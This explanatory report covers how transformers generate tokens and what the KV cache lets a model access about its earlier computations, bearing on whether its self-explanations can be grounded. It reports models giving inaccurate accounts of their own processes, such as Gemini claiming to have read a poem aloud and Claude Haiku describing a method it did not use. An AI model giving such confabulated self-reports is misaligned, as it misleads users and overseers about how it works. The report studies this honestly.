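# What a transformer can access about the causes of its own earlier tokens

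## How does a language model produce a token, and what are the token's causes?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. A program outside the network then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Users often ask a model why it gave a particular answer, and it gives a fluent account of its reasons. Whether that account can be true depends on two things that researchers disagree about: how much of the process behind the earlier token is still available when the model writes the account, and whether the model uses any of it.

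### From text to probabilities

Most large language models are transformers, the standard architecture for such models according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each token position. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* compares it to a memory or communication channel that every part of the network reads from and writes to. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations, which differ for every text. The model computes them using its weights, which are set during training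 and stay the same for every text.

Attention moves information from one token's residual stream to another's, while the feedforward block, the other main part of a layer, works on one position at a time. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the query as the information a token is looking for, the key as what it offers, and the value as the content it contributes. The network compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, gives more weight to the closer matches, and adds the weighted values to the current residual stream. Information flows only forwards through the text, and which earlier computations a position can access depends on the layer.

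After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and these form the next-token distribution. Suppose a user asks a model to name a fruit and the distribution is apple 0.60, mango 0.25, fig 0.12 and quince 0.03. (This example treats each fruit as a single token and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, which in a real model has many thousands of entries.) No step so far is random, so the same weights and text would give the same four numbers again, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

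### Temperature, sampling and the loop

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probability distribution before a token is picked. The program divides every logit by the temperature T and then applies softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to one. At T = 1 the fruit probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.5 apple rises to about 0.82 and quince falls to 0.002, and at T = 2 apple drops to 0.43 and quince rises to almost 0.10. Whoever calls the model chooses the value. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 accepted values from 0 to 2, with a default of 1 (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*).

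The program then samples a token, using noise from a random number generator outside the network. Over many runs it would choose "quince" about three times in a hundred, and it does so in this run, at T = 1. The program appends "quince" to the context, which is all the text the model receives, and runs the network again to get the distribution for the next token.

The program stores the keys and values of all past tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *Cartridges* (2025) divides generation into a "prefill" phase, which computes the cache for the initial prompt, and a "decode" phase, which adds to the cache token by token. In this report, "prefill" instead means text that someone else places in the model's reply, which the model then continues as if it had written that text itself.

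### The causes of "quince"

The user now asks, "Why quince?" Several things contributed to that token, and they differ a good deal in what they leave behind.

| Cause | Its part in producing "quince" | What could remain when the user asks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Fixed how the network turns any text into probabilities | All of them, since the same weights compute the answer; the model does not receive them as text it can read |
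| Visible text | Asked for a fruit, and set the scene for the reply | All of it, as long as it still fits in the context |
| Intermediate activations | Carried the computation from the request to the four probabilities | Part of them, through the keys and values at each layer and position |
| Decoding settings | Left quince at 3 per cent, because T was 1 | Nothing direct; at most, hints in the style of the text |
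| Sampling noise | Picked quince over the other fruits | Nothing except the word "quince" |
| Outside edits | None in this run, but a prefill could have put "quince" there | The inserted word, with no reliable label of who wrote it; edits to activations can leave traces in the keys and values |

Most of the later dispute concerns the row on activations. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) states that the network's computation at the next position depends only on the current token and the accumulated KV cache. Earlier computation can therefore influence the answer only through that token or the cache, and the weights determine how the network uses them. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the cache as the system's internal state, in the control-engineering sense.

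A user who asks "Why quince?" may also want to know either why quince was a candidate at all or why it came out rather than apple. The weights, the text, the activations and the temperature explain why quince had a 3 per cent chance. Those same causes made apple twenty times as likely, and only the sampling noise determined that quince came out instead. Even a complete account of the network's computation would therefore not explain why quince was selected over apple.

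The model produces its answer through the same loop. The context now holds the original request, the word "quince" and the new question. From these the network computes a distribution over the first token of the answer, perhaps "I" or "Because". The program draws one, appends it and continues. An opening such as "I wanted something less" makes "common" a likely next word, regardless of what happened when the fruit was chosen. Because each draw is random, two runs from the same point may explain the same quince differently, one citing a wish to avoid the obvious choice and the other citing autumn orchards, even though the causes of the quince are the same in both.

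### Grounded reports, privileged access and confabulation

A grounded report is a self-report that would change if the internal state it describes were different. This criterion comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. A report can be accurate without being grounded. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may be repeating a phrase it learned in training that doesn't depend on its current state. If the fruit model said that it had leaned towards apple, we could test whether the report was grounded by altering the model's earlier activations so that it leaned towards mango, leaving the text unchanged, and checking whether the report changed too. Lindsey also requires the influence to be internal, so a report doesn't qualify if the model works out its own state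 by rereading its output.

Privileged access means having an advantage over an onlooker in learning about one's own internal states. The usual human example, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also uses, is hunger, which a person can feel but others must infer from signs. For AI systems, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining introspection as a process that yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

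Comșa and Shanahan require only that an introspective self-report be accurate and that some causal process link it to the state it describes. By this definition, a model introspects when it reads its own text and correctly guesses that its temperature is low, even though it has no direct access to the setting. Song and colleagues object that this is like an experimenter taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the reading when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but nobody would call that introspection.

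Song and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models write "factual", neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second test, models judging their own temperature did no better than other models shown the same prompt and sentence, and neither group did better than chance. This is good evidence against privileged access to temperature, but weaker evidence about anything else. Temperature acts on the logits after the network computes them, so there was little reason to expect a trace of it inside the network.

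Activations are a fairer target, but it is hard to show that a correct report needed them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input representations, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models. A correct answer about an internal state therefore does not show that the model used that state. Singh and colleagues also hold that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own states as states and not merely react to them.

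Confabulation is a plausible explanation produced without access to the cause it claims to describe, and without intent to deceive. For example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not do. Some of the other steps loosely match the computation (the rhymes of the first lines did influence the later ones), but Comșa and Shanahan judge that the account as a whole most likely imitates human self-reports in the training data. Psychologists have documented confabulation in people since the 1970s. A confabulated explanation can also be correct by luck, so its plausibility doesn't show whether it came from access to the cause.

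### Two starting points

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), Microsoft researcher Advait Sarkar argues that a model's explanations of its own output are never real explanations. When a model is asked to explain an output O, producing the explanation E is "simply another execution of the language model", a new series of next-token predictions that aims to satisfy the request. A true explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, parameters or activations that took part in producing O. If the model cannot draw on that information while generating E, then E cannot reflect it. Sarkar holds that requesting the answer and the explanation in one prompt may well improve the answer, but still does not ground the explanation in the mechanism. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they appear to describe. He thinks they can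 help users reflect on an output, but he would have chatbots attach a disclaimer to them.

Sarkar supports this with studies in which models misdescribed the reasons for their predictions, and with the example of the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had invented were real and were told that they were. The lawyers' example illustrates misplaced trust more than failed self-explanation, since they were asking about the world and not about how the model had produced the citations. The argument depends on its "if" clause. E certainly comes from another execution, but that execution can still start from material the old one left behind. Sarkar allows that the earlier text may be in the context but does not discuss the keys and values.

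Those who start from the architecture build on that omission. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) set out the case in a text they gave to a model. They argue that keys and values make activations from earlier positions available to later computation, so it is wrong to claim that a language model cannot introspect on its earlier states even in principle. They credit the writer Janus for this account of information flow. Their experiment used concept injection: they added a vector that stands for a concept, such as "death", to the model's activations while it processed a first exchange with fixed wording. They then removed the vector and asked the model about it. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to arrive through the cached keys and values. The difference was large with some prompts and almost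 vanished with others. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) recounts an earlier argument by the philosopher Robert Long, who wrote in 2023 that language models are not inherently incapable of introspection and that developers could train them to do it.

A model that can use its cache to explain an earlier token does not necessarily do so when a user asks an ordinary question. Lindsey, whose results are among the most favourable to introspection, reports that failures remain the norm, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds the evidence for privileged access mixed. A model asked "Why quince?" might consult what its earlier activations left in the cache, or it might infer possible causes from the text alone, as any outsider could. The architecture allows both, but neither can recover the random number used to select "quince", because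 that number never entered the network.

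## Which earlier computations can later positions read?

By the time the model starts to answer "Why quince?", the KV cache holds keys and values for every layer at every earlier position. At the new position, each layer can read only the keys and values from the same layer, which limits how much of the earlier computation the new position can use and determines how late in the network it becomes available.

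### The layer rule

Number the layers from 1 to L, and write x(l, t) for the residual stream at position t after layer l. At the bottom, x(0, t) is the vector that stands for the token itself. Layer l computes a query, a key and a value at each position from what the layer below left there:

q(l, t) = Wq(l) · x(l − 1, t)

k(l, t) = Wk(l) · x(l − 1, t)

v(l, t) = Wv(l) · x(l − 1, t)

Each W is a matrix of trained weights. The attention weight that position t gives to position s, which may be t itself or any earlier position, is

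α(l, t, s) = softmax over s ≤ t of [q(l, t) · k(l, s) / √d]

Here d is the length of a key. The layer passes the weighted sum of the values v(l, s) through one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream at t. The feedforward block works on the result, and its output completes x(l, t). (These formulas leave out normalisation, the encoding of word order and the division of attention into parallel heads.)

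Earlier positions enter these formulas only as x(l − 1, s). *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) gives the same rule for a standard transformer, where the representation at layer l can use past representations only from layers l′ < l.

Suppose a piece of information first appears in layer l at position s, as part of x(l, s). The keys and values of layer l + 1 are the first that can carry it, so later positions can read it from that layer upwards. If one of them uses it to compute a new result, still later positions can read that result from layer l + 2 at the earliest. Each handover from one position to another takes at least one layer, so a chain can have at most L − l handovers. A single attention step can reach back across the whole context, so the distance between positions does not affect this limit.

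No later position can read the top layer's output, x(L, s), because there is no layer L + 1 to turn it into keys and values. Nor can later positions read the logits or the next-token distribution, which the network computes from that output. Once the program has drawn a token, the four fruit probabilities are therefore no longer available. From this stage, only the token is passed on, as input to the bottom of the network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can convey at most about 17 bits, whereas the distribution it was drawn from contained 100,000 numbers.

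The network computed the fruit probabilities at the last position of the request, before "quince" existed. The next position holds "quince", and its output predicts the token after that. An answer can therefore draw on what led to "quince" only if information from the position before the word reaches it, either directly or through an intermediate position.

### A four-layer example

Take a model with four layers. The request ends at position 10, "quince" stands at position 11, the user's question follows, and the first token of the answer comes from the computation at position 15. Suppose that layer 1 at position 10 registers that the user wants a fruit, and that layer 3 at the same position settles on apple as the leading candidate. (Real networks spread such facts over many layers.)

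The fact about the request is in x(1, 10), and the keys and values of layers 2, 3 and 4 can all carry it unless an intervening layer overwrites it. Position 15 can read it in layer 2, which leaves the feedforward block of layer 2 and two full layers to process it. The fact can also travel in stages. Position 12 might read it in layer 2 and combine it with the word "quince", position 14 might read the combination in layer 3, and position 15 might read that result in layer 4. Three handovers are the maximum for a fact from layer 1.

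Apple's lead first appears in x(3, 10), so only the keys and values of layer 4 can carry it. After position 15 reads it there, only one feedforward block remains before the output. That may be enough to make "apple" a likely next token, for instance if the user has asked which other fruit was close, but it leaves little computation for comparing apple's lead with mango's or relating either to the wording of the request. Position 16 cannot read what position 15 computed from the lead in layer 4. It can only read the lead from position 10 again or use the token that position 15 produced.

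| Layer where a fact first appears | Keys and values that can carry it | Longest chain of handovers | Computation left after the earliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layers 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | Feedforward block of layer 2, then layers 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Layers 3 and 4 | 2 | Feedforward block of layer 3, then layer 4 |
| 3 | Layer 4 | 1 | Feedforward block of layer 4 |
| 4 | None | 0 | None |

Models in use have far more layers, but a signal can still form late. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. They added the concept vector in layers 21 to 42 during the first exchange, so later positions could read traces of it from about layer 22. To see when the model's "yes" or "no" formed, they used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. A difference between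 runs with and without the injection appeared only at about layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62, and shrank sharply in the last two or three. The logit lens detects only what already resembles an output token, so the information may have been present earlier in another form. But later positions can read a "yes" that forms at layer 60 only in the last four layers.

### What the cache leaves out

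The program keeps keys and values and discards the rest. Old queries are not needed, because each new position compares its own query with the stored keys. The program also discards the attention weights, although they are the most direct record of which earlier words a position drew on. If the model's output attributes its choice of "quince" to the user's earlier mention of autumn, it makes a claim about a flow of information whose attention weights no longer exist.

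Later positions also cannot directly read the inner values of the feedforward blocks. A feedforward block typically expands its input to several times the width of the residual stream, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and shrinks the result back to the original width. Only this final result is added to the residual stream. The inner values depend entirely on the block's input, so a later position that could read enough of that input might in principle recompute them. It would have to do so in higher layers, whose weights are different and are used for other computations.

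Later positions can read an earlier position's residual stream only through the keys and values that the matrices Wk and Wv compute from it. If one of these matrices maps a direction in the residual stream to zero, the keys or values it produces contain nothing from that direction, though another layer's matrices may preserve it.

### The trade-off between early and late layers

In *information flow in transformers*, the writer nostalgebraist explains the layer rule with a programming analogy. A function runs once for each token. Its memory is a series of blocks, one for each layer's keys and values, and each block has one cell per position. The function must visit the blocks in order, once each. On each visit, it first writes to the cell for its own position, then reads that cell and all earlier ones.

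In the post's example, the text so far is "Fido is a" and the next word should be "dog". The function writes to the first block before it has read anything, so that block holds a separate representation of each word, made without information from the others. Only later blocks can reflect how the words relate. A block that the function visits 80 per cent of the way through can hold the results of much longer calculations than one it visits after 20 per cent, but the function can read it only when a fifth of its run is left. Nostalgebraist calls the data in early blocks "weak", since little computation went into it, and the data in late blocks "strong". The function has much more time to process the weak data than the strong data.

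This trade-off seems to make explaining an earlier choice difficult, since the finished preference for apple probably sits in a late block, which leaves few layers for the work of composing an explanation. A long answer helps because the model can read the late blocks again at each new token, and whatever it writes returns to the bottom of the network, where all the layers can process it. The model could first write "apple was close" and then use every layer to reason about that statement. However, it would then be reasoning about its own sentence, which may be wrong. *Introspection in LLMs* also offers a guess that training which rewards self-evaluation moves the choice of a response into earlier layers, leaving later layers room to work on it.

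According to nostalgebraist, the layer rule exists because of training, when the complete text is available from the start and the hardware can run layer 1 at all positions at once, then layer 2, and so on. If the first layer at "is" needed the top layer's result at "Fido", it would have to wait until the whole network had finished with "Fido". The rule removes that wait, and the results are the same whether the network processes the positions together or one by one. The rule looks wasteful during generation, because the upper-layer results from earlier tokens are already in memory when the next token begins.

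Fan and colleagues measured how the restriction affects accuracy on small tasks that require a model to keep updating a state. In one, a standard transformer had to work out where an agent on a grid ended up after a long series of forward moves and left or right turns. It reached 68 per cent accuracy. In another, it followed 100 random program statements that set, raised or lowered three variables, sometimes on a condition, and scored 33.7 per cent. Their explanation matches the limit on handovers: each update moves the current value up one layer, until no layers are left. Extra depth should then help, but the evidence is mixed. Going from four layers to eight raised the score to 47.4 per cent with three variables, but lowered it from 37.5 to 29.1 per cent with five. Difficulty in learning the task probably also affected the scores.

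The same researchers built the Feedback Transformer, which does not have the restriction. It merges the representations from all layers at a position into one memory vector, which every layer at later positions can read. This model scored 100 per cent on the grid task and 99.1 per cent on the three-variable programs, but it has to process training text one token at a time. *TransformerFAM* (2024) describes other designs that feed the top layer's output back to lower layers, and proposes feedback between intermediate layers instead. In a model with feedback from the top, later positions could read the top layer's output from earlier positions, which they cannot do in a standard transformer.

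### Janus's argument and the number of routes

Janus made the case that the architecture permits introspection in a 2025 post on X, *How Information Flows Through Transformers*. The post treats the network as a grid. The residual stream carries information upwards through the layers at one position, and the keys and values carry it to the right, across positions, within one layer. Consider information that starts in the keys and values of one layer and ends up in the attention step n layers higher and m positions later. It must make n moves up and m moves to the right, in any order, and the number of possible orders is

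C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! × n!)

Information moving up one layer and forward two positions can take three routes. It can move forward both positions in the lower layer, both in the upper layer, or one in each. For 60 layers and 1,000 positions, the number of routes has 99 digits. Janus takes this as support for the view that introspection is possible in principle, and treats how models use these routes in practice as a separate question.

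The layer rule alone shows that one step of generation can in principle pass more than the text to the next, since the results of every layer but the last can reach later positions. The number of routes adds little to this conclusion, and it isn't huge for the most processed information. Information that first appears in layer L − 1 enters only the keys and values of layer L, so n is 0 and there is one route to any later position, however long the text. For information from layer L − 2, there are m + 1 routes. The number is huge for information from low in the network, much of which is closer to the text.

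The number of routes also doesn't measure how much information gets through. All the routes to a given point end in the same residual stream, a vector of a few thousand numbers, and they share the vectors along the way. A longer text multiplies the routes but doesn't widen these vectors. Janus acknowledges that the width of the residual stream is a bottleneck, but expects the redundancy among routes to help later positions reconstruct earlier states. That may be true of a trained network, but an untrained network with random weights has just as many routes and can't report anything.

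Studies of what moves between positions suggest that less information moves than attention allows. An informal experiment in *Information between tokens* took the first layer's output in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, at every position except the first three, and searched for an input that would reproduce it. The search recovered the end of the prompt, "red or blue depending on the time of day", but none of the first three tokens. Every later position could read those tokens through attention, yet too little information about them had reached the later positions for the search to identify them. The experiment covered only one prompt and one layer, and a better search might have found more. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces the flow of information through a whole network as a graph and keeps only the most important nodes and connections for each prediction. The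 method selects for sparse graphs, so it doesn't prove that the remaining routes are unused, but it treats a small part of the network as enough to account for a prediction.

A model may not use the access it has. *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, an essay on models' reports about themselves, cites Janus to explain how a model could access its earlier states. Its summary of Janus's argument is that the internal states behind each token influence the computation of every later token, which omits the restriction on layers. The essay also describes a model failing to use such access. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Haiku, when asked how it had added two numbers, described the method taught in school, although its activations showed a different one. Some of the intermediate results must have been in layers that later positions could read,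 so the architecture did not prevent a better answer.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave models a document containing Janus's argument and the abstract of Lindsey's study, and its effect differed between models. When the question correctly described the injection, the document raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 50 per cent (chance) to 70 per cent. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. Both models are transformers, so the argument is equally true of both. These results show how models respond to such a document and can't confirm or refute what it says about the architecture.

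### Designs that keep less

In the description so far, each layer has its own keys and values for every earlier position. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers have found several ways to store less.

One way to save space is grouped-query attention, in which several of a layer's parallel attention heads share the same keys and values, though each head has its own query. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 numbers and a layer has 32 heads that each use values of 128 numbers. Without sharing, the values at one position also total 4,096 numbers. If every four heads share a set, 1,024 remain, and one layer's values can no longer carry everything in the residual stream. Multi-head latent attention instead stores one short vector per layer and position and derives the keys and values of all heads from it. Neither method changes which layers can read from which.

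Sharing keys and values between layers does change which earlier computations later positions can read. If layer 4 of the four-layer model reuses the keys and values of layer 3, it reads vectors computed from x(2, s). Later positions can then no longer read apple's lead, which first appeared in layer 3.

With sliding-window attention, a layer reads only the most recent positions, so the limit on handovers also limits how far information can travel. If each layer of the four-layer model has a window of four positions, the current one and the three before it, each handover covers at most three positions. Apple's lead has one handover available, so position 13 can still read it but position 15 can't. The fact that the user wanted a fruit has three handovers and can travel up to nine positions. Positions beyond these limits can get either piece of information only through the text.

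Many models that use windows also have some layers with full attention, and the highest of these determines which computations distant later positions can read. If layer 3 has full attention and layer 4 has a window, later positions can read facts from layers 1 and 2 at any distance, but can read a fact from layer 3 only within three positions.

Other designs replace attention in some layers with a recurrent state, a fixed amount of memory that the layer updates at every token. Later positions can't look up an earlier position separately, because the state mixes its contribution with all the others, and new material can weaken or overwrite it. Fan and colleagues also tested an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on their program task. With three variables it scored 82.8 per cent, far better than the standard transformer, because it could update a value in place without moving it up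 a layer. With five variables it scored only 32.1 per cent, and they attribute the drop to having to keep every value in a single vector. The recurrent layers in current language models mostly use simpler updates than an LSTM, so the comparison is loose, but their capacity is also fixed, however long the text is.

Cache eviction saves memory while the model is running by deleting keys and values that the serving software estimates will matter least, such as those of old positions or positions that have received little attention. The software bases these estimates on how useful a position has been for continuing the text, but a question about an earlier word may make a neglected position relevant. A user can still scroll up and see the request and the word "quince" even if the software has deleted the keys and values from the position where the model compared the fruits.

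## Is the cache a memory of what happened or a recomputation from the text?

Software that has deleted cached keys and values can rebuild them by running the same model over the text, as long as it still has the request and the word "quince". This recovers the keys and values from the position where the network compared the fruits and ranked apple first. If the model then uses that ranking in its answer, it is not obvious whether it remembers the earlier choice or works it out again.

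### Why a rerun restores the cache

At the bottom of the network, x(0, s) depends only on the token at position s and the weights. Each layer works only on what the layer below left, so the keys and values of every layer also depend only on tokens and weights. Write C(t) for all the keys and values up to position t, W for the weights, and w1 to wt for the tokens. Then

C(t) = F(W; w1, …, wt)

The function F contains no random step. A random draw can affect C(t) only through the token it picked.

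The keys and values at position 10 don't depend on anything after it, including the question "Why quince?". Rerunning the network over the longer transcript therefore restores the states it had when it chose the fruit. This is also faster than the original generation because the network can compute the keys and values for an entire input text in one pass, as *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared generation with and without a cache in six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens each way, reprocessing the whole text for every new token when it had no cache. The program always took the most probable token, so there was no sampling noise. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both times but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache. The researchers also recomputed keys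 and values from the residual stream entering each layer and compared them with the cached ones. In layers with full attention, the two were identical.

Rebuilding the cache has to follow the model's design. In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers use a sliding window. A full rerun reproduced the model's 30 tokens, but a shortcut that ignored the windows and their position numbering lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 49.2 to 25.0 per cent, which is about chance.

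Qasim and colleagues also swapped one prompt's residual stream for another's at a single layer. Whichever layer they used, a model processing a question about the language spoken in France then answered "Canberra", the answer to the other prompt. What the model does next depends on its present state, however that state came about, so a planted state would work just as well as one the model had computed itself.

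### What the transcript doesn't give an outsider

The cached states are computed from the text and the model's weights, and someone who reads the transcript has only the text. The transcript shows that the word was "quince", but not that "apple" had a 60 per cent chance or was the top candidate at layer 3. A reader might guess that "apple" was likely, but can't look up the states. The cache only saves time, but even without it the model would have more information than its readers, because it applies its own weights to the text and they can't.

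Anyone with a copy of the weights can also run F and inspect more than the model can, including the four fruit probabilities, which later positions cannot access. This doesn't rule out privileged access as Song and colleagues define it, since the weights would count as special knowledge.

A different model reading the same transcript computes different states because it has different weights. Suppose it gives mango the highest probability after the same request. Asked "Why quince?", it could use the information about mango in its cache to report that mango had been close. The report would be based on its own states but wrong about the model that wrote "quince". Comparing a model's self-reports with another model's guesses about it is therefore a reasonable test of whether the model uses its own cached states. The test is weaker when the two models share much of their training, because their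 states may be similar.

### Remembering and re-deriving

The cache can be read as a memory, because the network computed the keys and values when it chose the fruit and its later answer draws on them. It can also be read as part of a recomputation, since only the weights and the transcript need to persist and any rerun would reproduce the keys and values as intermediate results.

For an ordinary conversation, the two readings make the same predictions:

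- Deleting and rebuilding the cache should not affect the answer, apart from rounding and the usual sampling noise.
- The same model should be able to explain "quince" equally well in a new session, provided it receives the complete transcript.
- A different model with the same transcript should lack whatever advantage the original model's states provide.

Memory and recomputation differ when the cache doesn't match the text. If the cache acts as a memory, the model's answer should follow the stored states even where rerunning the text would produce different ones. The concept injections by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues create this mismatch by altering the stored states and leaving the text alone. With the document about introspection in the prompt, their main model gave "yes" a probability of 39.9 per cent when the cache contained an injected concept, and 0.8 per cent when it didn't. Rerunning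 the text would build the cache without the injection, so deleting the altered cache and starting again from the text would have returned the probability to 0.8 per cent.

This supports "remembers" as a description of the mechanism, at least under that prompt. Without the document, the two probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2 per cent, so the stored states barely affected the answer. KV patching, which replaces cached keys and values with those from another prompt, produces the same kind of mismatch. The mismatch can also arise without an experimenter, if the serving software evicts the keys and values of some old tokens but keeps those of later ones. The later ones may still contain information from the evicted text, because the network computed them while it had access to that text.

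"Re-derives" can also mean, more weakly, that the model infers a likely reason for an earlier token from the text alone. This is a claim about how the model uses its states, and if it is true, the model should explain its earlier tokens no better than other capable readers could. Software's ability to rebuild the cache is not evidence for this claim, because a rebuilt cache gives the model the same access as the original.

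### Rounding

F gives exactly the same result only if the computer performs the same operations in the same order. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can change a sum. The blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* gives an extreme case in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

The order often depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. Simon Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changes in batch size as the main reason identical requests get different replies. In the lab's test, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same request 1,000 times without random sampling and produced 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly reports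 that replies from OpenAI's API diverged at a small number of token positions even with fixed random seeds.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how far activations move when the batch size changes. He ran three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same texts at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size typically moved the residual stream vector at the end of the prompt by 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of the vector's length. In float16, which keeps three more bits of precision, the shift was about an eighth as large. In 32-bit arithmetic, it was less than a millionth of the vector's length in one model and almost always zero in the other two.

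Shifts this small rarely change what can be read from the activations. Khatri trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify a sentence's sentiment or detect spam from the activations. When only the numerical settings changed, 0.076 per cent of the probes' classifications at the end of the prompt changed. In a rebuilt cache, apple should therefore still be ahead, unless it was almost tied with another fruit.

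The effect on newly generated text is larger, because a tiny shift can reverse a near-tie between two tokens, and every later token then follows from a different text. In bfloat16, a change of batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1 per cent of cases, and by the twentieth token 25 per cent of the paired runs were on different tokens. None diverged in 32-bit arithmetic. A rerun over a saved transcript avoids this problem because the tokens are already fixed.

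*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) appears to contradict the claim that a rerun restores the cache. Chodavarapu and Xu compared generation with and without a cache in float16, and all 31,500 pairs of runs produced different text. They attribute this to rounding, because no token changed when they repeated the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic. The 32-bit result fits the other evidence, but the main result looks too large for rounding alone. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, averaged above 10 between the next-token distributions with and without the cache. In the control experiment, which used the same models and number format, it averaged about 0.11 and roughly 1 per cent of tokens changed. Some other difference between the cached and uncached runs probably contributed to the main result.

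Mixture-of-experts models add a source of variation besides rounding. They send each token to a few of many specialised feedforward blocks, called experts, and an expert may accept only a limited number of tokens. *DiFR* (2025) notes that which experts a token uses can depend on the other sequences the server is processing at the same time. Other users' requests then become another input to F, and a later rerun may send "quince" through a different expert.

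So a cache can contain slight traces of the conditions under which the network computed it. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), an attacker could use such irregularities to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load. That attacker would analyse outputs from outside the model, and Khatri's probes are also external tools. Neither work shows that a model can detect or use the rounding in its own cache.

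It would be hard for a model to detect the rounding. Khatri found that the shifts have no consistent direction. The difference between batch sizes 4 and 16 was about as large as the difference between 4 and 8, whereas a steady drift would have made it larger. The model also has no exact version of its states to compare with the rounded ones. Even if it could detect the rounding, that would reveal something about the server but nothing about the random number that selected "quince".

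### What deployed systems remove before the question

A rerun needs the original text, but chat services and coding tools often change that text between turns. For example, many current models work through a request in writing before they reply, and developers often leave this text, which they call "thinking", out of later turns.

Suppose the model's reasoning text was "Most people would say apple, so pick something rarer". With that sentence in context, the probability of quince might have been 70 per cent instead of 3. The service then removes the reasoning, and the user asks "Why quince?". Since the text before "quince" has changed, the software has to recompute the keys and values for the tokens after the removed passage. With the new cache, apple is again by far the most likely answer and quince is at 3 per cent. If the model now reports that it leaned towards apple, its report is based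 on its present cache but is false about the original choice.

Anthropic's rules have changed over the past year. In August 2025, Anthropic's *extended thinking* said developers could omit reasoning from previous turns except when the model was using tools. A January 2026 copy of *Extended thinking* from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, states that Anthropic's API automatically ignores reasoning from previous turns.

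By September 2026, Anthropic asked developers using Claude Fable 5.1 to send earlier replies back unchanged, including the reasoning blocks (*preserved thinking*). Each reasoning block carries a cryptographic signature, which the API uses to check that nothing before the block has changed. If a developer has edited an earlier message, the API rejects the request by default, but the developer can have it drop the first affected block and every later reasoning block instead. The check applies by default to accounts created since 31 August 2026, and Anthropic plans to apply it to all users with later models.

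Summaries remove more. When a conversation grows too long, Anthropic recommends replacing it with one message that contains a summary and the next instruction, which leaves none of the earlier reasoning. If the summary mentions only that the assistant suggested quince, the software can't rebuild the position at the end of the original request, because the request is gone. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also clear or compress reasoning text and tool outputs.

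A service may also switch models mid-conversation, for instance when the first is unavailable. Anthropic's API then drops any reasoning block the new model can't read. Anthropic also restricts the transfer of sessions or reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. Even with the complete text, the new model would compute its own states instead of recovering those of the first.

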